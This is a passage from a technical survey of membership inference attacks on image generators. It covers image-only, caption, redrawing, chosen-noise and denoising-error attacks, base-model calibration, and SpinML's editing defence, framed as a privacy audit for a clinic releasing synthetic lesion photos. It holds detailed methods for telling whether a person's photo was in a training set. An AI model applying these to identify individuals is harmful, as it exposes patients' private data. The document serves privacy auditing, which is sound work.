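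Pretraining can shift the scores in the opposite direction. Amin and colleagues point out that a public model's pretraining data may already include the held-out data. If Stable Diffusion was pretrained on some of the public lesion photos now used as non-members, the released images may be unusually close to them, and the audit will understate what fine-tuning added.

Ward, Wang and Cheng (2025), in *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks*, object to the ratio itself. It only checks whether the candidate lies in a region where synthetic data is denser than reference data, so a non-member that happens to resemble a member gets a high score as well. Their attack, Gen-LRA, asks how much adding the candidate to the reference set $R$ would help to explain the synthetic data $S$ near it:

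$$\text{score}(x) = \log \hat p(S \mid R \cup \{x\}) - \log \hat p(S \mid R)$$

If the density estimate places a small bump $K$ around each of the $n$ reference records, each synthetic record $s_i$ contributes approximately

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\frac{K(s_i, x)}{\hat p_R(s_i)} - 1\right).$$

A synthetic record counts for more if it is close to the candidate and in a region where reference records are rare. DOMIAS corrects for reference density only at the candidate, while Gen-LRA does so at every nearby synthetic record. In a benchmark of 1,525 synthetic datasets, Gen-LRA ranked first more than twice as often as any competing attack. The datasets were all tabular, so Gen-LRA's advantage on images is unproven. Images would first need an encoder, and density estimates get worse as the number of dimensions grows.

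### Training a classifier on the released images

An attacker can also train a classifier to recognize members, using the released images as a substitute for them. LOGAN, by Hayes and colleagues (2017), is the original version. As Hilprecht and colleagues describe it, the attacker trains a new GAN on the released images and keeps its discriminator, the network that learns to tell the GAN's training images from its generated images. The discriminator's output for the candidate, $D'(x)$, is the score. Chung and colleagues describe a simpler form, in which a classifier $h$ learns to separate released images from real non-members. *Generated Distributions Are All You Need for Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also uses the simpler form, but the non-members can come from a source that is only similar to the members' source.

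The simpler form has four steps:

1. Label the released images 1 and the real non-members 0.
2. Train $h$ to predict the label, by minimising the loss below.
3. Feed the candidate to $h$.
4. Flag it if $h(x)$ is above a threshold.

$$-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log h(s_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log\left(1 - h(r_j)\right)$$

Here the $r_j$ are the real non-members. With unlimited data, the best possible classifier is

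$$h(x) = \frac{p_S(x)}{p_S(x) + p_R(x)},$$

which rises and falls with the DOMIAS ratio. The classifier therefore estimates the same quantity, without the need to choose a distance or estimate two densities.

Generated images have faint artefacts that real photos lack, and a classifier can separate the two groups by these alone. The candidate is always a real photo, so it looks like a non-member even when it is a member. Coscia and colleagues found this pattern when they used Zhang's attack in their vehicle experiment. Their classifier distinguished generated vehicle pictures from real ones with 99.3% accuracy. At a 0.2% false-positive rate, it flagged 97% of the generated images but only 2% or 6% of the real members, depending on how closely the captions matched.

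Even those small figures may be too high. The two photo collections were mismatched, and the researchers kept whichever training round did best on the test photos. They also prompted the generator with the non-members' captions, which an attacker with a fixed release can't do. On the other hand, a clinic's small fine-tuning set should leave a stronger trace than Stable Diffusion's original training set.

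An attacker could try to hide the artefacts by passing every real photo, including the candidate, through Stable Diffusion's public autoencoder before training the classifier. The real photos would then carry the decoder's artefacts too, though they might still differ from the generated images in other ways.

An owner has another way round the problem, which Scassola and colleagues propose for tables:

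1. Build two training sets that share some records but also contain different ones, $T_1$ and $T_2$.
2. Train the same kind of generator on each and make two synthetic datasets.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two synthetic datasets apart, continuing until its AUC on them reaches 0.99.
4. Test whether it can tell the real records in $T_1$ from those in $T_2$.

Both synthetic datasets come from the same kind of generator, so the classifier can't separate them by their shared artefacts and has to rely on differences between the two runs. If those differences also separate $T_1$ from $T_2$, the synthetic data has leaked information about its training records. The method needs only two training runs and no outside data. However, it measures something slightly different, since the attacker knows that each record was in exactly one of the two sets. Scassola and colleagues tested it on three tabular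 datasets, not on images.

### Choosing features, neighbours and the size of the release

Pixel distance is adequate when all the pictures are aligned. The image-only attack of Chen and colleagues used only pixel distance, on faces cropped and aligned in the same way. When they had access to the generator's internals, they also tried LPIPS, a distance based on a neural network's responses, and the AUC changed by at most 0.02. Hilprecht's team found that the choice of distance had a larger effect on digits. Keeping the 40 main directions of variation in the pixels gave 99.75% accuracy on sets of 100 from the VAE, while a description based on the directions of edges gave 83.5%.

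Learned features are a better default than pixel distance for comparing lesion photos, because two pictures of the same lesion from slightly different angles can be further apart in pixels than pictures of two different lesions on similar skin. However, an encoder trained to recognise objects may produce nearly the same features for any two brown moles and miss the pattern of hairs and freckles that identifies one patient. An owner should therefore run at least one attack based on pixel distance and one based on learned features.

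The best $k$ depends on how the generator leaks. Suppose a member has one near-copy in the release, with a similarity of 0.97, and its other neighbours are all at 0.70. A non-member's neighbours are all at 0.78. With $k = 1$, the member scores 0.97 and the non-member 0.78. With $k = 3$, the averages are 0.79 and 0.78, and with $k = 5$ they are 0.75 and 0.78, so the non-member scores higher. A large $k$ works better when the generator makes many pictures that are all a little closer to the member than they would be if it had not been in the training set. If the clinic redraws each photo three times with image-to-image generation, $k = 3$ is a natural choice. The owner should choose $k$ using the auxiliary photos, not the test photos.

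More released images help the attacker, but how much they help depends again on the kind of leak. Chen and colleagues varied the number of images from a GAN trained on 20,000 faces. Going from 64 images to 100,000 raised the AUC of their closest-image attack only from 0.51 to 0.55. LOGAN's AUC rose from 0.51 to a peak of 0.58 at 60,000 images. Geometry explains why gains are slow when there are no copies to find. The typical distance to the closest of $m$ images shrinks in proportion to $m^{-1/D}$, where $D$ is the number of independent ways the pictures vary. If $D$ is 50, ten times as many images reduce that distance by only about 4.5%.

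Rare copies behave differently. If each generated image has a probability $q$ of being a near-copy of a particular photo, the chance that the release contains at least one is

$$1 - (1-q)^m.$$

If $q$ is one in 10,000, this probability is about 10% for 1,000 images, 63% for 10,000 and almost 100% for 100,000. An audit of 1,000 images is therefore weak evidence about a release of 100,000 from the same generator. The owner should attack the exact set that will go online. If a second batch follows, the owner should attack both batches together.

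### Candidates that differ from the training file

The outsider may not hold the same file that the clinic used. A patient's photo could reach an insurer as a screenshot, a crop or a copy compressed by a messaging app. Pixel distance is very sensitive to these changes. If a crop shifts a one-pixel-wide hair sideways by one pixel, the hair adds to the distance at both its old and new positions. Learned features usually tolerate small shifts and mild compression better, but a tight crop that removes the surrounding skin can change them too.

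An altered copy makes a simple threshold unreliable. In the worked example, a crop that lowered all of B's similarities by 0.07 would reduce its average from 0.86 to 0.79. That would turn a false alarm into a correct rejection, even though the crop has nothing to do with membership. The ratio to reference photos is probably steadier, because the crop lowers the similarity to both the released images and the reference photos.

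An attacker can also undo some of the damage by trying several crops and mirror images of the candidate and keeping the best match. The owner can measure the effect by repeating the attack with altered copies:

1. Resize and crop the candidates exactly as the training script did, and record the score as a baseline.
2. Apply the same alteration, such as a 10% crop or heavy JPEG compression, to every member and every non-member.
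3. Run the attack again, with the search over crops and mirror images.
4. Report both scores, and treat the baseline as the cautious one.

Altering only one group would create exactly the kind of difference that the model-free check exists to catch.

### What the images alone leave out

Chen and colleagues attacked the same generators with different levels of access, which gives a direct measure of what an image-only attacker misses. These are the AUCs for two generators trained on 20,000 CelebA faces, after correction with a reference generator:

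| What the attacker has | GAN | VAE |
|---|---|---|
| Released images only | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Control over the generator's random input | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| The generator's weights | 0.68 | 0.94 |

The two generators look equally safe from their images alone. An attacker who has the weights can search for the input that best reproduces a candidate photo, and the VAE reproduces its training photos much better than others. A fixed release is a random sample of what the generator can make, so it may contain nothing close to a given training photo. Poor image quality can also hide a leak, which Chen and colleagues suggest is why the image-only attack did little better than guessing on their two weakest GANs. A low image-only score therefore does not justify releasing the generator as well.

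The gap was much smaller for small training sets. For GANs trained on 1,024 faces or fewer, the image-only attack did as well as the one with access to the weights, with AUCs of at least 0.95 for one GAN and 0.89 for the other. Those GANs were trained from scratch, and a fine-tuned diffusion model may copy less of its training data. Even so, a clinic with a few hundred photos shouldn't assume that keeping the generator private will hide most of what it has memorised.

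## Testing by querying the generator or looking inside it

Owners who plan to release only images can still test the generator to find leakage that an image-only attack missed. A query attack uses prompts to steer the generator towards the candidate photo, and an internal-access attack measures how well the network denoises that photo.

"Query" has two meanings in this literature. In a query attack, one query returns a finished picture, which typically takes dozens of runs of the denoising network. Papers on internal-access attacks often count each run as a query. The counts below are therefore in images for query attacks and in network runs for internal-access attacks.

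### One generic prompt for a collection of faces

In the least demanding query attack, the attacker requests many images with the same general prompt. Holme, Storgaard and Bigdeli tried this in *Membership Inference Attacks for Face Images Against Fine-Tuned Latent Diffusion Models* (2025), using photos much like those in a private collection. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on 1,120 staff portraits from the Technical University of Denmark (DTU) and generated 2,500 pictures with the prompt "a dtu headshot". They then trained a classifier to tell these pictures from 2,500 others made by a second generator, which was fine-tuned on portraits from Aalborg University.

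Both sets came from generators, so the classifier could not succeed just by spotting the artefacts of generated images. When real Aalborg photos replaced the generated ones, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.71 on the same test photos.

The result depended mainly on which portraits served as non-members. The AUC was 0.86 with Aalborg portraits but only 0.53, close to guessing, with DTU portraits left out of fine-tuning. The classifier had learned to recognize DTU portraits in general rather than the specific ones the generator had trained on.

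Holme and colleagues conclude that their attack works for whole datasets but not for single photos, but the claim about whole datasets may be too strong. The unused DTU portraits scored almost as high as the used ones, so a test of the unused set as a whole would probably also come out positive. Part of the 0.86 AUC is also unrelated to DTU, because the attack still reached 0.66 when the researchers replaced the generated DTU pictures with pictures from a Stable Diffusion model that they had not fine-tuned.

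### Generating from the candidate's caption

A caption that describes one particular photo gives the attacker more to work with. Pang and Wang (2025), in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Diffusion Models*, use it in five steps:

1. If the candidate has no caption, have a captioning model write one.
2. Request several pictures with that caption.
3. Divide the candidate and each picture into patches, typically 196, and compute the similarity of each pair of matching patches with a pretrained encoder.
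4. Average over the pictures, which leaves one number per patch.
5. Feed these numbers to a classifier trained on a shadow model, for which the attacker knows the members.

With $m$ pictures $g_1, \dots, g_m$ and an encoder $e_j$ for patch $j$, the numbers are

$$a_j(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{sim}\left(e_j(x), e_j(g_i)\right).$$

Their justification comes from the training loss. Whenever the network predicts the noise in $x_t$, it also implies an estimate of the clean photo:

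$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad \|x_0 - \hat x_0\|^2 = \frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$$

Training that reduces the noise error on a member therefore brings this estimate closer to the member. However, the argument covers a single denoising step that starts from a noisy copy of the photo. The attack starts from pure noise, and only the caption can lead the generator to the photo.

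Pang and Wang fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on 100 captioned pictures at a time, for 500 passes through the set. Their highest AUCs were 0.95 for celebrity faces, 0.93 for everyday photos from COCO, and 0.85 for pictures from Wikipedia. They considered four scenarios, which differ in whether the attacker has the true caption and whether half of the auxiliary photos are members. These are the results of their main comparison, on faces:

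| Scenario | True caption | Known members | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Yes | Yes | 0.93 | 53% |
| II | No | Yes | 0.93 | 60% |
| III | Yes | No | 0.94 | 54% |
| IV | No | No | 0.93 | 57% |

The differences between the rows mean little. With 100 members, a TPR of 53% has a 95% interval of about 43% to 63%, and a 1% false-positive rate allows only one false alarm among 100 non-members.

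The attack did so well in scenarios II and IV because the attacker first fine-tuned the captioning model on the auxiliary photos, so that it imitated the style of the training captions. With an ordinary captioning model, the AUC on faces fell to about 0.60 in both scenarios. Training a shadow model from a different family of generators than the target did less harm, and the AUC on faces was still 0.85 to 0.87.

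Membership was much harder to detect when the fine-tuning set was larger. On COCO, doubling the set from 100 to 200 photos reduced the TPR from 58% to 30% in scenario I and from 38% to 9% in scenario III.

The clinic's captions are only disease names, and hundreds of patients share each one. The prompt "melanoma" could match any of the melanoma photos, so this attack would probably do much worse against the clinic than against a collection in which every photo has its own detailed caption.

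### Redrawing the candidate

Many image generators accept a picture as well as a prompt. In *GenAI Confessions*, Bohacek and Farid use this to test whether the generator tends to return to a photo it has trained on. They redraw the candidate $x$ at six image-to-image strengths between 0.02 and 1.0, ten times at each, using its caption as the prompt. They then measure how far each result $\hat x_{i,j}$ has drifted, using DreamSim, a distance designed to reflect human judgements of similarity. The smallest distance at each strength $i$ is

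$$d_i = \min_{j = 1,\dots,10} \text{DreamSim}(x, \hat x_{i,j}),$$

and a logistic regression predicts membership from the six values. A member should drift less.

They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v2.1 for 100 steps on 100 smartphone photos of street scenes around San Francisco. Each photo had a similar non-member counterpart taken over the same two days. At a strength of 0.02, every redrawn picture stayed close to its original, and the average distances for members and non-members differed by only 0.1 standard deviations. The gap grew to 1.0 standard deviations at a strength of 0.4 and to 2.1 at 0.8.

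The gap was also 2.1 at full strength, where the generator ignores the candidate and works from the caption alone. Much of the redrawing test's power therefore seems to come from the caption, not the redrawing. The exact wording mattered less, as the gap at full strength was still 1.5 when the prompt was a different description of the same photo.

The test identified 74% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. That figure is probably too high, because each round of testing used only about 40 non-members, so a single false positive would push the rate above 1%. Each member also appeared twice in the data, with two captions, and a random split could put one copy in the classifier's training set and the other in its test set. Half of the non-members were DALL-E pictures instead of photos, though their distances were similar to those of the non-member photos.

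Bohacek and Farid also report a true positive rate of 90% on 74 images from Stable Diffusion's original training set. Carlini and colleagues had already shown that the generator reproduces these images, and DALL-E generated all the non-member images, so this result reveals little about ordinary pre-training images.

### Starting from noise that contains a trace of the candidate

Generation supposedly starts from pure noise, but Stable Diffusion's training never quite reaches it. At the last timestep $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}$ is about 0.068, so even the noisiest training example still contains the photo at about 7% of its original strength. In *Noise as a Probe*, Lian and colleagues argue that the network learns to use this faint trace as a hint about the finished picture, and that fine-tuning strengthens the link for members. Their attack has three steps:

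1. Turn the candidate into starting noise by running the sampler of the public base model backwards.
2. Give this noise and the candidate's caption to the fine-tuned generator.
3. Measure the pixel distance between the result and the candidate, and flag the candidate if the distance is small.

Running the sampler backwards is known as DDIM inversion. Each step uses the estimate $\hat x_0$ of the clean photo from above and adds back the noise that the network predicts:

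$$\tilde x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat x_0(\tilde x_{t-1}) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(\tilde x_{t-1}, t-1)$$

The special noise helps because it widens the gap between members and non-members. On COCO, replacing random starting noise with noise from inversion (here using the fine-tuned model itself) lowered the average distance from 0.40 to 0.25 for members and raised it from 0.50 to 0.54 for non-members.

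Lian and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on four collections, drawing members and non-members from the same source each time. They also re-ran the caption attack of Pang and Wang on the same generators:

| Fine-tuning set | AUC, chosen noise | TPR at 1% FPR, chosen noise | TPR at 1% FPR, caption attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 416 Pokémon pictures | 0.82 | 14.0% | 7.3% |
| 500 pictures from a text-to-image collection | 0.89 | 21.6% | 17.4% |
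| 2,500 COCO photos | 0.90 | 21.8% | 14.6% |
| 1,000 Flickr photos | 0.76 | 16.0% | 5.2% |

The caption attack did far worse here than in the original experiments, where it caught 53% to 60% of members on faces. The larger fine-tuning sets probably explain part of the difference, and the length of training may explain more. An owner therefore can't apply a leakage figure from a paper that used 100 photos to a collection of 1,000.

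The chosen-noise attack needs only one generated image per candidate and no shadow model, but it does need a good caption. With captions from an ordinary captioning model, the TPR dropped to between 4.8% and 6.8% on the three collections tested. The attacker must also be able to set the starting noise, which common open-source software allows but an app with only a prompt box doesn't. Knowing the exact base model is less important. Inverting with Stable Diffusion v1.5 instead of v1.4 lowered the TPR only slightly, though a more distant model, SDXL-Turbo, reduced it to 8.4%.

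### Pre-training data

Qi and colleagues reword captions to test for images from a generator's original training, where most attacks are much weaker. They argue that if the generator has memorised an image, slightly different captions should all reproduce it, while the results for an image outside the training data should vary more.

A language model rewrites the candidate's caption in three ways, changing the wording, the style or some of the content. The attacker requests ten images for each new version $\hat c$ and compares each image $\hat x$ with the candidate. The comparison uses image embeddings $h_v$ and the text embeddings $h_t$ of automatic descriptions $d$:

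$$s(x, \hat x) = h_v(x)\cdot h_v(\hat x) + h_t(d_x)\cdot h_t(d_{\hat x})$$

Averaging only the highest scores reduces the effect of random variation between images. The final score subtracts the result for the original caption $c$ from the combined result for the reworded ones:

$$\text{score}(x) = s_f(x, \hat c) - s_f(x, c)$$

On LAION-mi, the attack had an AUC of about 0.66 against three versions of Stable Diffusion v1. It caught 13.7% to 16.7% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, where guessing would catch 5%. On FlickrMIA-25, it had an AUC of 0.67 against Stable Diffusion 3.5 and caught 18.3% of members at the same false-positive rate. Pang and Wang's caption attack reached an AUC of about 0.60 on LAION-mi. Four well-known attacks with access to the network's internals scored between 0.48 and 0.55.

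Some of the signal may come from the captions, because the non-member captions in LAION-mi are machine translations. Rewording could change a translated caption more or less than an original one.

A weak signal can still be enough for a photo agency. When Qi and colleagues combined the evidence from sets of 30 images, the AUC for recognising a training set exceeded 0.95. Any systematic difference between the captions would also add up across a set.

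### Measuring the denoising error directly

An attacker who has the model's weights can add a known amount of noise to the candidate photo and check how well the network removes it. For Stable Diffusion, the attacker does this to the compressed version of the photo. Four attacks from 2023 and 2024 are the usual baselines. In their scores, $x_t$ is the candidate with random noise $\epsilon$ at level $t$, and $\tilde x_t$ is the candidate after inversion to that level.

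**Loss** is the error that training tries to reduce:

$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|$$

It varies with the random noise, so attackers usually average several draws.

**SecMI** takes one deterministic step towards more noise and one step back, then measures how far the picture has moved. Apart from a factor that depends only on $t$, this is the difference between two neighbouring predictions:

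$$\|\epsilon_\theta(\tilde x_t, t) - \epsilon_\theta(\tilde x_{t+1}, t+1)\|$$

**PIA** replaces the random noise with the network's own prediction for the clean photo, $\epsilon_0 = \epsilon_\theta(x, 0)$, and checks whether the network predicts the same noise again at level $t$:

$$\left\|\epsilon_0 - \epsilon_\theta\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_0,\; t\right)\right\|$$

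This takes only two network calls.

**CLiD** measures how much the caption $c$ helps, compared with an empty prompt $\varnothing$:

$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|^2$$

A low loss, SecMI or PIA value suggests membership. A high CLiD value also suggests membership, because the network learned the photo and its caption together.

The noise level can matter as much as the choice of attack. Joseph and Hoshen (2026), in *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models*, ran PIA on a generator fine-tuned on COCO photos. At the default level, $t = 500$, PIA identified 2.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. Tuning the level on separate photos, to between 250 and 300, raised this to 17.4%, so an audit that relied on the default would have missed most of this leakage.

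An owner can use these attacks as a conservative check on the pictures, since pictures generated from prompts alone can't reveal more about the training photos than the network that made them. If a strong attack with internal access finds little, the pictures probably leak little too. A high score shows that the generator leaks, but the pictures might not. This reasoning doesn't apply to image-to-image redraws, because the generator takes the private photos as input.

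### Crowded neighbourhoods

Do and Alabi, whose method DIME dates from August 2026, start from a network that fits its training photos perfectly. Given a noisy picture $g$, such a network estimates the clean photo as a weighted average of the training photos $x_i$:

$$\hat x_0(g) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\, x_i, \qquad r_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|g - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_i\|^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right)$$

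When there is little noise and the candidate is a member, almost all the weight in the average falls on the candidate. Older attacks in effect check whether the average is close to the candidate, but it can also be close to a non-member by coincidence. For example, if each "photo" is a single number and the training set contains only −1 and 1, then 0 is not a member, yet it equals the average of −1 and 1.

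The spread of the photos behind the average reveals the coincidence. If $Y$ is a training photo drawn with probabilities $r_i$ and scaled by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, its expected squared distance from the scaled candidate has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Y - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x\|^2 = \|\mathbb{E}[Y] - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x\|^2 + \text{tr}\,\text{Cov}(Y)$$

In the example, the distance to the average is 0 but the spread is 1.

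DIME estimates the distance from the size of the predicted noise, and the spread from how much the prediction changes when it nudges the scaled candidate in each of $q$ random directions. The score is a weighted sum of the two estimates, with weights tuned on separate photos. Computing the score takes $q + 1$ network calls.

The most relevant test used a small generator trained from scratch on 1,000 CelebA faces, and no person appeared in both the member and non-member sets. With 11 calls, DIME had an AUC of 0.869 and identified 22.4% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 16.2% for the best competing attack. On a generator trained on half of CIFAR-10, it identified 30.9% of members with two calls and 50.8% with 31.

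### Difficulty calibration across noise levels

A plain photo is easier to denoise than a detailed one, whether or not the network trained on it. In an invented example, photo A, a member, shows a hairy forearm, and its denoising error fell from 0.200 before fine-tuning to 0.170 afterwards. Photo B, a non-member, shows smooth skin, and its error is 0.050 both times. An attack that classifies low-error photos as members would flag B and miss A.

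If the attacker has the base model from which fine-tuning started, the correction is simple. Joseph and Hoshen, writing in October 2026, subtract the logarithm of the base model's error from that of the fine-tuned model:

$$r_{\text{ref}}(x) = \log L_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - \log L_{\text{base}}(x)$$

A low value suggests membership. Photo A scores −0.16 and photo B scores 0, which puts them in the right order.

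The experiments used Stable Diffusion v1.4 fine-tuned on Pokémon pictures, COCO photos and Flickr photos. With one call to each model and no captions, the method identified between 90.6% and 96.9% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. With 20 calls in total, it identified at least 96.6% on every set. CLiD identified 44.0% to 64.8%, even though it was given the true captions.

These numbers matter to the clinic because anyone who downloads a generator fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion can usually download the base model too. With a LoRA, switching off the added matrices restores the base model exactly. Owners who release such a generator should assume that outsiders who hold a training photo can recognise it as a member, unless their own test shows otherwise. The non-members in that test must come from the same source as the members, because fine-tuning on one university's portraits, for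 instance, would probably lower the error on all portraits in that style, not only the training photos.

When no base model is available, Joseph and Hoshen compare the photo's error at one noise level with its error at a lower and a higher level. They describe the noise level by $\lambda = \log(\bar\alpha_t / (1-\bar\alpha_t))$, which is high when there is little noise:

$$r_{\text{temp}}(x) = \log L(x, \lambda^*) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log L(x, \lambda^* - 2.5) + \log L(x, \lambda^* + 2.5)\right]$$

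If a detailed photo has four times the error of a plain one at every noise level, the method adds $\log 4$ once and subtracts half of it twice, so it cancels. Training lowers the error mainly within a certain range of noise levels, so members show a dip at $\lambda^*$ relative to the levels on either side. Without the logarithm, the method did worse than the uncorrected loss.

Using 15 calls and no captions, this version caught 29.2% of members on COCO and 30.3% on Flickr, compared with 17.4% and 17.1% for a well-tuned PIA. On the Pokémon pictures, PIA caught slightly more, 61.3% against 55.8%. Joseph and Hoshen suggest that these pictures are so similar that difficulty hardly varies.

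The best noise level also depends on how the developers trained the generator. It moved from $\lambda^* = -0.5$ to $1.75$ when the training loss measured errors in the noise instead of in the clean picture, so an owner should repeat the search for each type of generator.

It isn't clear whether this method is stronger than DIME. On CIFAR-10 it identified 62.3% of members and DIME identified 50.8%, but the two teams attacked different generators. Joseph and Hoshen's generator was probably easier to attack, since PIA identified 25.8% of members on it and 14.2% on Do and Alabi's.

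### Choosing a test

An owner who has the generator and its base model should start by comparing them, which is the strongest of these tests and works with as few as two network calls. If outsiders can send prompts, the owner should also run the caption attack, plus the redrawing attack if the service accepts pictures and the chosen-noise attack if it accepts starting noise.

The table below shows TPRs at 1% FPR unless marked otherwise. The rows for loss, SecMI, PIA, CLiD and both forms of calibration come from the same COCO experiment by Joseph and Hoshen, so they are directly comparable. The other results come from different generators and photos, and the redrawing test was too small to count as fully fair.

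| Test | Access needed | Images or calls | Auxiliary data | Best result on a fair test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic prompt (Holme and colleagues) | Prompts | 2,500 images in total | Similar photos, to fine-tune a second generator | AUC 0.53 (1,120 portraits) |
| Caption comparison (Pang and Wang) | Prompts | Several images per photo | Similar photos, for a shadow model and captions | 60% (100 faces); at most 17.4% in the later re-run |
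| Redrawing (*GenAI Confessions*) | Image-to-image with adjustable strength | 60 images per photo | Caption; labelled photos to train the classifier | 74% (100 street photos) |
| Chosen starting noise (*Noise as a Probe*) | Prompts and starting noise | 1 image per photo | Caption and a similar public model | 21.8% (2,500 COCO photos) |
| Reworded captions (Qi and colleagues) | Prompts | 10 images per rewording | Caption, real or generated | 16.7% at 5% FPR (pre-training data) |
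| Loss | Denoising network | 10 calls | Photos for tuning | 7.2% |
| SecMI | Denoising network | 12 calls | Photos for setting the threshold | 6.8% |
| PIA | Denoising network | 2 calls | Photos for tuning | 17.4% |
| CLiD | Denoising network | 15 calls | True caption | 44.0% |
| DIME (Do and Alabi) | Denoising network | 11 calls | Labelled photos for tuning | 22.4% (1,000 faces, split by person) |
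| Calibration across noise levels | Denoising network | 15 calls | Photos for tuning | 29.2% |
| Calibration against the base model | Fine-tuned and base networks | 20 calls | Base model | 98.5% |

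## Editing photos before generation and filtering images after it

If tests find too much leakage, the owner can remove the most private parts of the photos before fine-tuning the generator, or filter the generated images before releasing them. Either step can lower a leakage score more than it reduces the actual risk to patients.

### Object-by-object editing in SpinML

*SpinML* (Zhang, Sequeira and Psounis, 2025) lets users choose how to edit each part of a photo separately. The user wants a small model for a home camera, such as one that reports what their dog is doing, but has no labelled photos to train it. They send a few edited reference photos to a server, which generates synthetic training images from them. The edits are meant to protect the original photos from this server, which receives the edited versions directly, whereas the clinic's outsider sees only generated images.

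The system works in four steps:

1. Software on the user's device cuts each reference photo into a target object, such as the dog, and a background.
2. The user chooses one of three sanitisation settings for each part (L0, L1 and L2 in the paper). "Text" sends only a word, such as "dog" or "bedroom". "Outline" adds the edges in that part of the photo or, for a person, the pose. "Raw" sends the word and the pixels themselves.
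3. The server fine-tunes Stable Diffusion v1.5 on any raw parts with DreamBooth. If it has only outlines, it first generates new pictures that follow them and fine-tunes on those. If it has only text, it uses the public generator unchanged.
4. The server generates the object with prompts such as "a dog is eating", fills in a background, and trains the small model on 1,600 of these images.

Three models each had a different task. The first was to classify a husky as playing, eating, sitting or sleeping, and the second was to classify an older person at home as eating, drinking, walking or reading. The third was to find a pill bottle in a bedroom.

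SpinML comes with two leakage measures. The first is mutual information, which measures how much the edited parts reveal about the original ones. For an original object or background $x_i$, with edited object $y_i^t$ and edited background $y_i^b$, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{I(x_i;\{y_i^t, y_i^b\})}{I(x_i; x_i)},$$

so 0% means that the server learns nothing about that part and 100% that it learns everything. The second measure is the average similarity between embeddings of the user's private photos and of the synthetic images. In the table, each pair of figures gives the object first and the background second. The last column is accuracy on real photos, or average precision for the pill bottle.

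| Task | Object | Background | Mutual information | Similarity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | Text | Text | 0% / 0% | 0.62 / 0.55 | 63.5% |
| Husky | Outline | Text | 0.89% / 0.70% | 0.72 / 0.57 | 57.1% |
| Husky | Raw | Text | 39.8% / 11.3% | 0.72 / 0.57 | 64.7% |
| Husky | Raw | Raw | 39.8% / 71.5% | 0.72 / 0.59 | 65.4% |
| Person | Text | Text | 0% / 0% | 0.54 / 0.46 | 41.2% |
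| Person | Text | Outline | 0.02% / 0.33% | 0.54 / 0.55 | 44.1% |
| Person | Text | Raw | 2.48% / 99.2% | 0.54 / 0.56 | 49.4% |
| Person | Outline | Text | 0.46% / 0.39% | 0.56 / 0.49 | 41.5% |
| Person | Outline | Outline | 0.42% / 0.68% | 0.55 / 0.56 | 45.2% |
| Person | Outline | Raw | 2.97% / 98.5% | 0.55 / 0.58 | 42.2% |
| Person | Raw | Raw | 3.45% / 98.5% | 0.64 / 0.58 | 44.2% |
| Bottle | Text | Text | 0% / 0% | 0.65 / 0.50 | 20.9% |
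| Bottle | Text | Outline | 0% / 0.30% | 0.65 / 0.53 | 57.5% |
| Bottle | Text | Raw | 0.24% / 99.99% | 0.65 / 0.59 | 88.0% |
| Bottle | Outline | Text | 0.07% / 0.03% | 0.63 / 0.51 | 93.6% |
| Bottle | Outline | Outline | 0.04% / 0.30% | 0.66 / 0.59 | 95.9% |
| Bottle | Outline | Raw | 0.24% / 99.99% | 0.65 / 0.60 | 97.9% |
| Bottle | Raw | Raw | 0.28% / 99.99% | 0.84 / 0.60 | 99.2% |

Hiding details of the photos hurt performance more on some tasks than on others. Sending only the edges of the pill bottle, with nothing from the bedroom, raised precision from 20.9% to 93.6%, close to the 99.2% that the raw photos gave. Sending the husky's edges lowered accuracy. Zhang and colleagues explain that the server did not know which outline went with which activity, so the generator might draw a playing dog from the outline of a sleeping one. The best husky result, 73.1%, came from combining images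 made from text alone with images made from the raw dog. Adding random noise to the dog's pixels gave only 42% to 44%, worse than sending no picture of the dog.

Some of these differences are too small to trust. All the husky accuracies are multiples of 1/156, so the test set probably had 156 photos, which would make the gap between hiding the dog and sharing it unedited only two photos. The 95% interval around 63.5% is roughly 56% to 71%.

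### What the SpinML scores can't settle

The mutual information figures for the objects are hard to trust. A part that the user sends raw should score 100%, because the server then has an exact copy, but the raw dog scored 39.8%, the raw person 3.45% and the raw pill bottle 0.28%. The bottle scored 0.24% when the user sent only the word "bottle" and the raw bedroom, so the score barely changed when the server also received the medicine label. Similarity rose from 0.65 to 0.84. Perhaps the mutual information estimate depends on how much of the picture an object fills.

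Sending the dog unedited also revealed 11.3% of the background, although the background was set to be sent as text. This happened because the software did not separate the two perfectly. An outline can also leak information because edge detection traces printed letters. A large enough edge map of a pill bottle might still show the name of the medicine.

Neither measure tests membership, because neither compares the user's photos with anyone else's. The similarity for the dog was 0.62 when the server had only the word "dog", so 0.72 is an increase of 0.10. Fine-tuning on one husky probably also makes the images more like other huskies. Finding how much of the increase is specific to this dog would require comparing the images with photos of huskies outside the reference set.

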